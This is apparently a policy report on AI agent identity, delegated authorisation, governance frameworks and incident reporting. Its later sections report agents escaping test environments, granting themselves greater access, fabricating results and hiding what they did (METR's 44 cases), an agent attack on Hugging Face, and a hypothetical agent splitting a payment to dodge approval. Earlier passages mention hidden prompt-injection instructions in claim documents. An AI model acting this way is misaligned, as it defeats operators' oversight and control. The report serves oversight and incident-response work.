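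Much of this technology already exists. A standard called OAuth lets a calendar app read someone's calendar without learning their password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, argues that delegating to an agent needn't work very differently. It requires that a third party, such as the hotel, can verify three things:

- it is dealing with an AI agent;
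- the agent is acting for a specific person;
- that person has given the agent permission for these specific actions.

Setting permissions is harder for an agent than for a calendar app, which does the same few things every day. An agent with a broad instruction may try to use tools and data that nobody expected. Permission to "make payments" is therefore too vague, and NIST points to a newer extension of OAuth that can express a permission closer to "one hotel in Lisbon, up to £240".

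SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, advised NIST to separate an agent's identity from its permissions. The agent would keep one lasting identity, so that auditors could follow it over time, but would receive new permissions for each task and lose them afterwards.

### Following one delegation

Suppose the traveller from the earlier Lisbon example lets the agent spend up to £600. The agent pays £355 for the flight and a bag, which leaves £245. It then starts a sub-agent to book the hotel, with a limit of £240. The sub-agent books a room for two nights at £115 a night, for a total of £230.

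For the hotel to check this, each party has to sign a record:

| Record | Who signs it | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller's grant | The traveller | The agent's identifier; travel to Lisbon only; £600 in total; expires on Friday; the agent may delegate |
| The agent's grant | The agent | The sub-agent's identifier; a link to the traveller's grant; hotels only; £240; expires in an hour; no further delegation |
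| The booking | The sub-agent | The hotel, dates and price; a link to the agent's grant; a number that works only once |
| The receipt | The hotel | A link to the booking; the amount and time |

The hotel, or its payment company, starts from the booking and works backwards. It checks the signatures and confirms that the sub-agent that signed the booking is the one named in the agent's grant. Each record must also stay within the limits of the one before it. Here the £230 booking is under the sub-agent's £240 limit, which is under the agent's £600 limit, and the sub-agent's one-hour permission ends before the agent's permission expires on Friday.

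It must also check that nobody has withdrawn permission. If the traveller cancels the £600 grant, the sub-agent's grant should stop working too, even if its hour isn't up.

Signatures alone can't enforce the total. Suppose the agent starts three sub-agents to try different booking sites and gives each a limit of £240. Each grant looks valid by itself, but together they allow £720 of spending when only £245 is left. Someone, probably the payment company, has to keep a running balance and accept a request only if:

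money spent + money reserved + new request ≤ £600

If two sub-agents each request £230 at the same moment, and the payment company checks both requests before subtracting either amount, it will approve both, even if the budget covers only one. The system in *Provable Authority* prevents this by reserving the money before issuing a single-use credential. After the first £230 is reserved, only £15 remains, so the second request fails. The single-use credential also stops anyone from copying a genuine booking and submitting it again.

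If the guest never arrives, the hotel can follow the records from the booking to the traveller. The records prove that the traveller allowed the agent to spend up to £600 on a trip to Lisbon, but not that the traveller wanted this hotel, and they reveal little about why the agent chose it. Whether the traveller, the deployer or the developer should bear the loss is a separate legal question.

### What the agent protocols supply

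Two protocols already connect many agents to the outside world. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives models a consistent way to find and use tools and data. According to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), MCP relies on OAuth for authorisation and a related standard, OpenID Connect, for authentication. The hotel sub-agent could use MCP to find a booking site's reservation tool and present its token.

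Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, does a similar job between agents. Each agent publishes a card listing its skills, its address and how callers must authenticate, and other agents can send it tasks. The card resembles the one Chan and colleagues proposed, but the agent's operator writes it. A signature on the card could identify who published it without confirming that the description is accurate.

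These protocols carry requests and credentials, but they don't keep the traveller's running balance or determine what the traveller would have wanted. They also don't guarantee that a sub-agent gets narrower permissions than the agent that started it. NIST mentions a separate specification, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to pass permissions down a chain of agents and narrow them along the way.

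MCP can also make it harder to tell who acted. It lets software request more information from the user partway through a task, and NIST warns that this could include a password. With the password, the agent could impersonate the user. Software can ignore the protocol's warning against using this feature for sensitive information.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members include identity specialists from technology companies and banks, told NIST that people expect more detailed control than the underlying identity systems can currently provide.

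### The US standards work

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), proposed a project on five topics: identifying agents, authorising them, linking them to the users who delegate to them, logging their actions, and tracking where their data and instructions came from. The NCCoE builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them.

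The paper consists largely of sensible questions, which show how unsettled the field was in February 2026. Should an agent's identity be permanent or last only for one task? How can an organisation limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what that will be? How can anyone ensure the log is tamper-proof?

The project also covers only agents that organisations run in their own operations, where they control both the agent and the systems it uses. It defers external agents from untrusted sources to possible later work. It would therefore cover the invoice agent from the earlier example, but not the agent that made forty bookings at someone else's hotel.

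The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting both people's and agents' tokens from theft and misuse. On 27 October it added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a set of principles for systems that manage agents' identities. The planned guide is further away, as NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still lists even a draft project description as a future step.

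The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, an official, says the government has no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

### How many agents made forty bookings?

It isn't obvious what counts as one agent for the purpose of assigning an identifier. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a user in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with agents built on other companies' models. Months later, the FBI explains that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the change. The Claudes could be counted as one agent, because they began as identical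 copies, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two aims. "Thin" identity connects every action to a human principal. "Thick" identity separates the agents into stable units, each with its own coherent goals.

For thin identity, the number of copies matters little as long as their records all lead to the same person. In practice, the right unit depends on what someone is trying to do:

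- To stop a harmful action, the deployer needs to identify each running copy.
- To find everything affected by a flaw, it needs to group the copies that share a model and instructions.
- To enforce a budget, it should count grants. If the limit applied to each copy, an agent allowed to spend £50 could start ten copies and spend £500.
- To find out who is responsible, investigators need to identify the principal.

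The hotel in Lisbon needs the last of these. If forty sub-agents had forty unrelated identifiers, they would look like forty customers.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identity won't be enough. They argue that because people will supervise long-running agents less and less closely, the law will have to penalise agents directly, and that a penalty on the wrong agent deters nothing. They propose the "A-corp", a company run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, and the AI manager could give other AIs narrower permissions.

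They expect each A-corp to end up behaving like a single agent. AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the managers would have reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. The survivors would pursue consistent goals and obey the law to avoid losing money, even if none of their AIs cared about the law.

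The argument for thin identity is stronger, because thin identity needs only certificates and registered owners. The argument for thick identity depends on AI managers that protect their resources, and current agents often don't. Claudius, for example, lost money running Anthropic's office shop. Competition might eventually remove A-corps run like that, but they could do a lot of harm before they ran out of money. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough, so the law would have to require A-corps before anyone knew whether they worked.

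### Privacy and power

If an agent books someone's travel, pays their bills and answers their email, its log records much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because much of the agents' activity passes through a few deployers. Governments or companies could abuse this ability to monitor agents.

One proposal is to collect more information only where the risk is higher, and to restrict who can see it. Researchers might get only statistics, while an investigator who wanted a named person's records would have to show a compelling need. There is a precedent in US commodities trading, where the regulator collects identifying information on traders whose positions exceed a certain size.

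Careful design can also limit what the other party learns. If the hotel could see the sub-agent's £240 limit, it would know it could charge another £10. The payment company could confirm that £230 is within the limit without revealing the limit. But this doesn't protect the traveller from the payment company. It also doesn't settle how long anyone should keep the logs, because some harms take a long time to appear, which is a reason to keep the logs for years, while privacy is a reason to delete them early.

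Whoever issues identifiers would also gain power. If banks and hotels accepted only agents from certified companies, people would feel pressure to use those companies, even if they logged too much or their agents worked poorly in the user's language. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that automatically gives websites free security certificates, as a model for keeping entry open. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratory platforms that handle pathogens. Both ideas seem sensible. A hotel, for example, can manage the risk of false bookings by taking deposits, without a national registry of agents.

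### Agents without identifiers, and identified agents that do harm

Anyone can download an open model and run an agent on their own computer, with no deployer to attach an identifier. Companies that rent out computing power could notice very large operations, though watching for them would give those companies sensitive information about their customers. Services could turn away agents without identifiers, but an agent can pass for a human customer by using a service's ordinary website, such as a hotel's. Checking identity documents would help only until agents could steal them or forge them convincingly. NIST says that companies may already struggle to distinguish consumers' agents from people, especially when users share their passwords.

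Identifiers will therefore work best with people who have no reason to hide. They would still help with many problems, because a traveller whose agent books forty rooms through carelessness is unlikely to have disguised it. A hotel could also accept identified agents on normal terms and ask everyone else to pay in advance. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards may not deter malicious users or reveal what they do.

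Finally, an agent can do harm even when its identity is known. The agent that paid the false caterer £1,800 could have had a unique identifier, valid authorisation from its company and a perfect log, and still have paid the fraudster. NIST also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a security flaw or find forgotten credentials that give it wider access. If the agent used those credentials, the log might attribute its actions to their original owner.

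Traceability mostly helps after an agent's first mistake. The victim can contact the deployer, who can cancel the agent's permissions and look for other agents with the same fault. Companies that expect others to trace their agents also have more reason to limit what those agents can do.

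## What should organisations that build or run agents do?

There is a growing amount of published advice for organisations that want to limit what their agents can do. OpenAI published an early set of practices in December 2023. Singapore's government published a framework for organisations that deploy agents in January 2026, and in August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, reported to the country's government on systems of many agents. None of this advice is legally binding.

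### OpenAI's seven practices

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the money, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent, so each can blame the others.

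The paper proposes that developers, deployers and users agree in advance on what each should do, so that after an accident people can check who fell short. It offers seven practices as a starting point.

| Practice | Who does what | A question the authors left open |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the agent suits the task | The deployer or user tests it in realistic conditions; the developer and deployer also test for dangerous abilities | How much testing is enough? |
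| Limit actions and require approval | The deployer blocks some actions; the user approves the most important ones | How can approval avoid becoming a rubber stamp? |
| Set cautious defaults | The developer trains the model to avoid needless disruption and ask when unsure; the deployer can add to this | What should happen when defaults conflict? |
| Make activity legible | The deployer shows the user the agent's reasoning and a list of its actions | How can users find the likeliest mistakes in a long list? |
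| Monitor automatically | The deployer or user has a second AI check the first | Can a monitor catch a much more intelligent agent? |
| Make actions attributable | Services ask for an agent's identifier before high-stakes dealings | Who could verify identities, and how? |
| Keep the agent interruptible | The deployer ensures that the user can stop the agent and its sub-agents | Who is responsible if nobody can stop it? |

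Some of these practices are hard to carry out. An agent that can't take a forbidden action itself might persuade a person by email to take it. A monitor that uses the same model as the agent could double the computing bill, which gives competing deployers a reason to monitor less. Stopping an agent partway can leave work unfinished, so Shavit and colleagues suggest that the agent prepare a fallback before it starts. If the agent is arranging a meeting, for example, the fallback could be a message telling anyone already invited that the meeting may not happen.

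They also wrote that the seven practices were not enough even for the AI systems of 2023, and did not cover how to stop attackers from hijacking an agent. This omission is serious for any agent that reads email or web pages.

### Singapore's framework

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives more practical advice to organisations that build their own agents or buy them. IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, is a Singapore government agency. When the first version came out, the government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), called it the world's first comprehensive guide to help companies deploy agents responsibly. Version 1.5 followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It has four dimensions:

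- Assess and bound the risks upfront. The organisation decides whether a task suits an agent at all, then limits what the agent can reach.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable. It assigns responsibilities to its own teams and its suppliers, and decides which actions need a person's approval.
- Implement technical controls and processes. It builds in limits, tests the agents, releases them gradually and monitors them.
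- Enable end-user responsibility. It tells users what the agent can do and whom to contact if something goes wrong. It also trains staff to oversee agents and to keep the skills they would need if an agent stopped working.

The risk of a task depends on how bad a mistake would be and how likely one is. Mistakes are worse when the agent has access to sensitive data or can take irreversible actions. They are more likely when the task is complex, the agent has more autonomy, or it is exposed to untrusted web pages.

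The main way to limit an agent's powers is least privilege, which means giving it only the tools and data it needs. For example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the whole web. IMDA prefers enforcing limits in software to instructing the agent to follow them. If an agent should never delete records, its account should lack permission to delete them. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

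IMDA recommends human checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. Letting the approver edit a complex plan may help, and a high-risk action can require a written reason. If the approver can't be reached, the system should block the action.

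Because human reviewers often approve an agent's actions too readily, IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject or change those actions and how quickly they respond. In the Gradient Institute's report, Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers more directly by planting known errors among the requests and counting how many they catch.

### Releasing agents in stages

IMDA also recommends staged release. An organisation can start with experienced users, a few trusted tools or less important systems, and expand from there.

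Suppose an insurer's agent mishandles 2% of claims, and the first complaint arrives after a week. By then, the agent will have made 140 mistakes if it handles all 1,000 of the insurer's daily claims, but only seven if it handles 5% of them. However, starting with a small share of claims is a poor way to test for rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in the 350 claims the agent would handle that week.

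GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, released coding agents in this way. In the first phase, which began in October 2025, only its own employees could use them, only on non-critical systems, and without access to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. During this phase, GovTech set up central logging and a way to connect to approved tools. The second phase, which was starting when version 1.5 came out, extends the agents to other government agencies and then to contractors. After the first phase, GovTech also loosened one control by letting users allow agents to run some commands in a sandbox without asking each time, so users have fewer requests to review.

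### How one company sorted its agent's work

Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT helpdesk system with an agent. Before the launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer. The user confirms the proposed solution, and a reviewer checks a sample of these cases biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and updates to live systems.

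This is a sensible way to divide the work, but access requests may be in the wrong group. Dayos treats them as fully reversible. If the agent gave an employee access to the payroll files by mistake, Dayos could withdraw it, but the employee might already have copied everyone's salary. The user's confirmation wouldn't help, because the user asked for the access. It would be safer to sort these requests by how sensitive the files are.

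### What version 1.5 added on many agents

Version 1.5 added a section on risks from systems of agents. One is agent sprawl, where an organisation creates agents faster than it can track them. Another is conflict, for example when a customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, but an agent that protects revenue blocks the refunds. The section also covers miscoordination, collusion on prices, and behaviour that tests of single agents can't predict.

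IMDA offers fewer remedies for the risks of multi-agent systems than for those of a single agent. It recommends that organisations have agents communicate in structured formats, limit the memory they share, and test them together as well as separately. A central register of agents would help with sprawl. IMDA also recommends reviewing changes to a system, because a small change to one agent can affect others. It says researchers are still studying how far multi-agent systems create new kinds of risk.

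### One insurer in three settings

Reid and colleagues concentrate on these risks. They divide systems of agents according to the least governance that all the interacting agents have in common:

- Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent.
- Federated governance: several organisations run agents under shared rules.
- Open environments: agents meet strangers, with no central authority.

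They examine how well four practices work in each setting: authorisation, oversight, attribution (finding out which agent caused an outcome and for whom it acted) and evaluation (establishing whether the system is fit for its purpose). The report lists options for each failure and identifies who could apply them. It doesn't prescribe particular controls, because the right ones depend on the stakes.

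Suppose a home insurer uses one agent to sort claims, a second to assess them and a third to pay them. A customer whose policy began on 1 March reports a kitchen leak on 3 March and mentions that it started on 27 February. The sorting agent writes only "leak reported on 3 March". The assessing agent assumes the leak started that day and approves £2,400, which the third agent pays.

The insurer can fix this by itself. As with the trip to Sydney, a form with required fields, which Reid and colleagues call a structured handoff, would have exposed the missing incident date. The insurer can also compare each decision with the customer's original message, and make the paying agent verify its authority for every payment instead of trusting the assessing agent. It can test the three agents together with incomplete claims, and it has all the logs to consult if something still goes wrong.

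Suppose the insurer joins a repair network, where builders' agents quote for jobs and schedule them under shared rules. For a valid claim, the insurer's agent sends a builder's agent a form that reads "authorised: £2,000", meaning the insurer will pay up to that amount after an inspection. The builder's agent takes the form as permission to start work and orders £1,500 of kitchen cabinets.

Structured handoffs no longer prevent the mistake, because the form is complete but the two companies mean different things by "authorised". The insurer can withdraw its own agent's permissions, but it can't cancel the builder's order, see the builder's logs or run its tests on the builder's agent. The network would have to define "authorised" for everyone, make both agents confirm the terms before committing, and allow a cooling-off period. It could also require each company to sign its logs and take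 part in joint tests.

Finally, suppose anyone can file a claim through the insurer's website. Someone's agent might write the claim and produce the invoices, and the documents might contain hidden instructions to approve it. One person could file claims under many names. The insurer has no shared rules to enforce and may not even know that it is dealing with an agent. It can end up in this position without changing its own system, if customers start sending agents instead of filling in the form themselves.

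Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate in an open environment. The insurer could restrict its agent to copying dates and amounts from documents into fixed fields, with no ability to make payments or follow links. Testers could then pose as dishonest claimants and try to break it. This is safer, but the restrictions remove much of the agent's flexibility.

Alternatively, the insurer could run a more general agent, for example one that finds builders anywhere on the internet, and rely on voluntary identity and reputation systems. But a dishonest builder's agent could register fifty identities that all recommend the builder. Security researchers who studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. According to Reid and colleagues, no reputation system in use both resists fake identities and encourages enough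 negative reports. For now, tightly restricting what the agent can do is the better choice for handling claims.

| Practice | The insurer's own agents | The repair network | Claims from anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The insurer can combine its own logs | Each company's logs stop at its own boundary unless the network joins them | The other agent may have no identity that anyone can verify |
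| Authorisation | The insurer can check and withdraw permissions at any time | It can't undo a deal or take back data by itself | It controls only its own agents, and could lose control of one that copied itself elsewhere |
| Oversight | It can see everything, but there may be too much to review | It can't see patterns across companies | Nobody is in a position to watch the whole system |
| Evaluation | It can test the whole system | It needs joint tests, or has to simulate the other agents | It can test against hostile agents, but the tests go out of date |

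### Can a company's checklist reach failures between companies?

One objection is that checklists for one company miss failures between companies. In the kind of example Reid and colleagues give, an insurer cuts its prices slightly, and thousands of customers' shopping agents switch to it at once. It raises its prices to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next cheapest insurer, which does the same. Every agent is doing its job, and every insurer could be following Singapore's framework in full. A delay before each switch would help, but only the marketplace could impose it on everyone.

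Competition can also weaken these practices. Shavit and colleagues describe a software company that feels pressure to use coding agents without human supervision because it believes a competitor is doing so, even if every company would prefer to go more slowly. Plans that work for one failure may also not work when many agents fail together. If a lender's chatbot fails on 1% of 1,000 loan applications, staff have to handle ten, but if the underlying model goes down, they have to handle all 1,000.

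IMDA partly covers relations with other companies. It recommends writing contracts that make each party's duties clear and asking suppliers what their agents can do and how they handle data. In one of its case studies, the drug company MSD by default prevents agents built into other companies' software from acting outside that software, because nobody may have fully tested how they behave across several systems. These measures help with suppliers but do little about strangers' agents or about agents across a whole market acting the same way at once.

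The objection is right about what the checklists leave out, but companies still need them. If a hostile document fools the insurer's agent, the agent still can't send money without permission. That protection works no matter who wrote the document or whether other insurers do the same. Preventing price swings or collusion, like saving the shared lake, requires a marketplace, a standards body or a government to act. A company that profits from collusion also has little reason to look for it.

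### Where the advice agrees and differs

All three papers recommend narrow permissions, human approval for high-stakes actions, records of what agents do, and a reliable way to stop them. They also recommend that people or organisations remain accountable.

The sources differ on who should act. Shavit and colleagues divide the work among developers, deployers and users, and suggest that data centres might also need to be able to shut agents down. IMDA writes mainly for deployers, who can do little about how a developer trains its model. Reid and colleagues assign some of the work to platforms, standards bodies and policymakers.

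They also differ on how agents should communicate with each other. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues asked whether agents should have to use ordinary language, so that people could audit their messages more easily. The two 2026 documents recommend structured forms instead. Forms seem better for routine work, since people can still read them if the boxes are clearly named.

The disagreement about accountability is harder to resolve. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. Reid and colleagues point out that some harms come from many reasonable actions, with no decisive mistake by anyone. They suggest making someone responsible for a system before it starts, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding the agent at fault. That works for the insurer's own agents, but nobody has that responsibility for a whole market.

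### Do the practices reduce harm?

None of the three documents measures whether organisations that follow its advice have fewer or less serious accidents. Singapore's case studies mostly describe what companies did, and the results they give tend to be savings of money or time. Dayos cut its annual licensing costs by $121,000. Cyber Sierra, which makes an agent that fills in security questionnaires, reports that a task that took more than 100 hours now takes 15 minutes. Neither case study gives the agent's error rate or the number of mistakes its controls prevented.

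Some individual practices have better evidence behind them. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, clearer limits on internet use almost eliminated GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside the exercise. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the planted commands than human testers did.

Other research supports IMDA's preference for limits that software enforces. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it. Newer models may do better than the older ones tested, but blocking an agent's access to a file prevents it from leaking the contents, however well it follows instructions.

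Testing can also find problems before release. Google and Singapore's government tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance, and it often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its written reasoning sometimes included the assumption that it had to use everything it had received. The testers could then write more specific instructions, though the case study doesn't report whether these solved the problem.

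This evidence shows that particular controls can work in tests, but not how much harm a full set of them prevents in daily use. Reid and colleagues say that data on real failures is scarce because companies discover many of them internally and worry about their reputations. An insurer could collect some of the missing evidence by sending a random half of its claims through an extra check, then having auditors count the wrong payments without knowing which claims got the check.

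## What do companies tell outsiders about their agents and their failures?

Most of what outsiders know about AI agents comes from the companies that build or run them. A business choosing an agent usually can't see the developer's test results, and it may never hear about the agent's past failures unless the developer publishes them.

### What developers publish

*The AI Agent Index*, first published in February 2025, showed that developers wrote plenty about what their agents could do but little about safety. For the second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied fewer products in more depth. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 prominent general-purpose agents publicly available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

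They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%), including 135 of the 240 entries on safety, testing and social impact (56%).

| Finding | Agents (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Developer publishes no results from its own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
| Developer invites outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
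| Developer publishes scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| Known security incidents or reported concerns | 8 |
| Developer publishes a system card for the agent itself | 4 |

A system card is a document describing a system's tests and known risks. The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Buyers of other agents often have only the card for the underlying model, which leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that the agent's developer added. HubSpot, for example, which lets businesses build agents on OpenAI's models, names the firm that tested its product for security weaknesses but doesn't publish the method or results.

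A blank entry doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and didn't test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied and only four made substantive comments. The products from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information for one of the eight safety entries. Claude Code had it for all eight, so publishing this information is feasible, at least for a large developer. The two editions cover agents chosen in different ways, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

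### What organisations report about themselves

Companies give a more reassuring picture when asked directly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, collects voluntary reports linked to a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023. The second version of its questionnaire includes questions about agents. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) describes the early answers from 31 organisations, 26 of which build or deploy agents.

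Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying risks from agents. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, its data and memory, and the other systems it connects to. One very small company said it checked what each AI tool "could do without human action".

These are the organisations' own accounts, and organisations that volunteer to report are probably more careful than average. Having a practice also doesn't mean it works. The figure of eight is more informative, because companies have little reason to understate their precautions, though some may have left out details. Assessing only the model would miss risks from its tools, such as the Lisbon agent's payment card.

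### When does a failure count as an incident?

Companies can't report failures consistently unless they agree on what to count. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises advice to NIST in which Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing US definitions of an incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions mainly cover attacks on computer systems, but if an office agent deletes customer records using a valid account, there may be no intruder.

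In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which includes a definition that treats the agent as the source of the problem. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It uses "super intelligence (SI)", now the US government's preferred term, where most people would write "AI". Its definition of an SI agent covers ordinary agents that combine a generative model with tools.

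They define two kinds of event:

- In a control incident, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit.
- A near-miss doesn't become a control incident, but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

An attacker's instruction counts as an instruction, so the agencies wouldn't class it as a control incident if hidden text on a web page hijacked an agent. The invoice agent that paid the false caterer wouldn't qualify either, because the fraudster directed the payment. But it would be a control incident if the agent split a genuine £1,800 bill into twenty £90 payments to avoid asking for approval, and the payments went out. If the bank's software blocked them all, it would probably be a near-miss.

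An operator may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so it needs the agent's inputs as well as its actions to classify the event. The joint definition also includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. An NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly, as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. The joint definition is more useful for prevention, because an agent that breaks out of a test and harms nobody may have found the same weakness as one that goes on to attack a hospital.

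### Ten voluntary practices

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and apply technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agents. |
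| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The agencies recommend that companies prepare by telling agents clearly what is in scope, restricting their network access, and assuming that the agents will often find and exploit badly configured systems. Companies should also agree in advance how to score an incident's severity, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them.

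Such a channel might have saved time in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its agents were the attackers until 20 July, and it said so publicly a day later.

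In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) reports that the agencies also warn against relying only on AI to monitor AI. They want outside auditors to assess companies' controls, and executives to hear about the risks before deciding to pause or restart a project. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors in testing because there was too much data for people to read.

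Stopping an agent can conflict with collecting evidence. Switching it off limits the damage but may erase its temporary files, while leaving it running to learn more gives it time to do further harm. An operator can reduce this conflict by copying logs to a separate system as the agent works. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities as areas for future work.

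The three reporting practices serve different audiences. If an agent steals passwords from a company, that company needs to know immediately which ones to change. A government agency can look for the same weakness elsewhere, and other developers can learn from a fuller account later. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also distinguishes ongoing sharing of safety information from a formal report to an authority about a particular event.

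### What METR found across companies

The broadest published record of agent incidents is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. It documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents escaped test environments, gave themselves greater access, fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information.

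The record shows that more than one developer has had this problem, but not how often it happens. Estimating the rate would require knowing how many tasks the agents performed and what share of incidents the companies noticed. According to Johnson, many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened in the summer of 2026 alone.

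After the Hugging Face attack, METR called on companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. Investigators would establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether agents colluded or deceived people, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

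Investigators would also look for the root cause. If an agent escaped through an open network connection, closing the connection would prevent another escape by that route. But if training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, the agent might find another way out. Investigators could search the training records for similar behaviour, or remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

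### The dispute over the July inquiry

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the attack. They received some of the access METR had asked for.

| What METR wants investigators to have | What they had in the July inquiry |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Complete transcripts, or environments to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 agents' transcripts with raw chains of thought, mostly from 7–13 July |
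| Interviews with staff | Conversations that OpenAI arranged |
| Searches of training data | Earlier episodes during training were out of scope |

OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, and Forlini reports that it asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, says the scope began on 26 June but most of the work covered that July week. Either way, the investigation left out the earlier episodes during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and how OpenAI investigated and responded. The investigators could therefore say a lot about what the agents did, but much less about what had taught them to do it or whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

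OpenAI covered a longer period in its own 37-page report and admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But Forlini points out that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it had given the agents, any code, or the real messages it had shown at a security conference.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the independent report. In a discussion of the report on the LessWrong forum, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one commenter argued that this gave OpenAI broad editorial control. Johnson reports that other critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organisations and ask why the companies don't hire established incident-response firms. A full inquiry would need both kinds of organisation, because incident-response firms know more about network break-ins, while METR and Redwood know more about why models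 misbehave.

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR thanked OpenAI for the transcripts and interviews and called the access "an excellent precedent".

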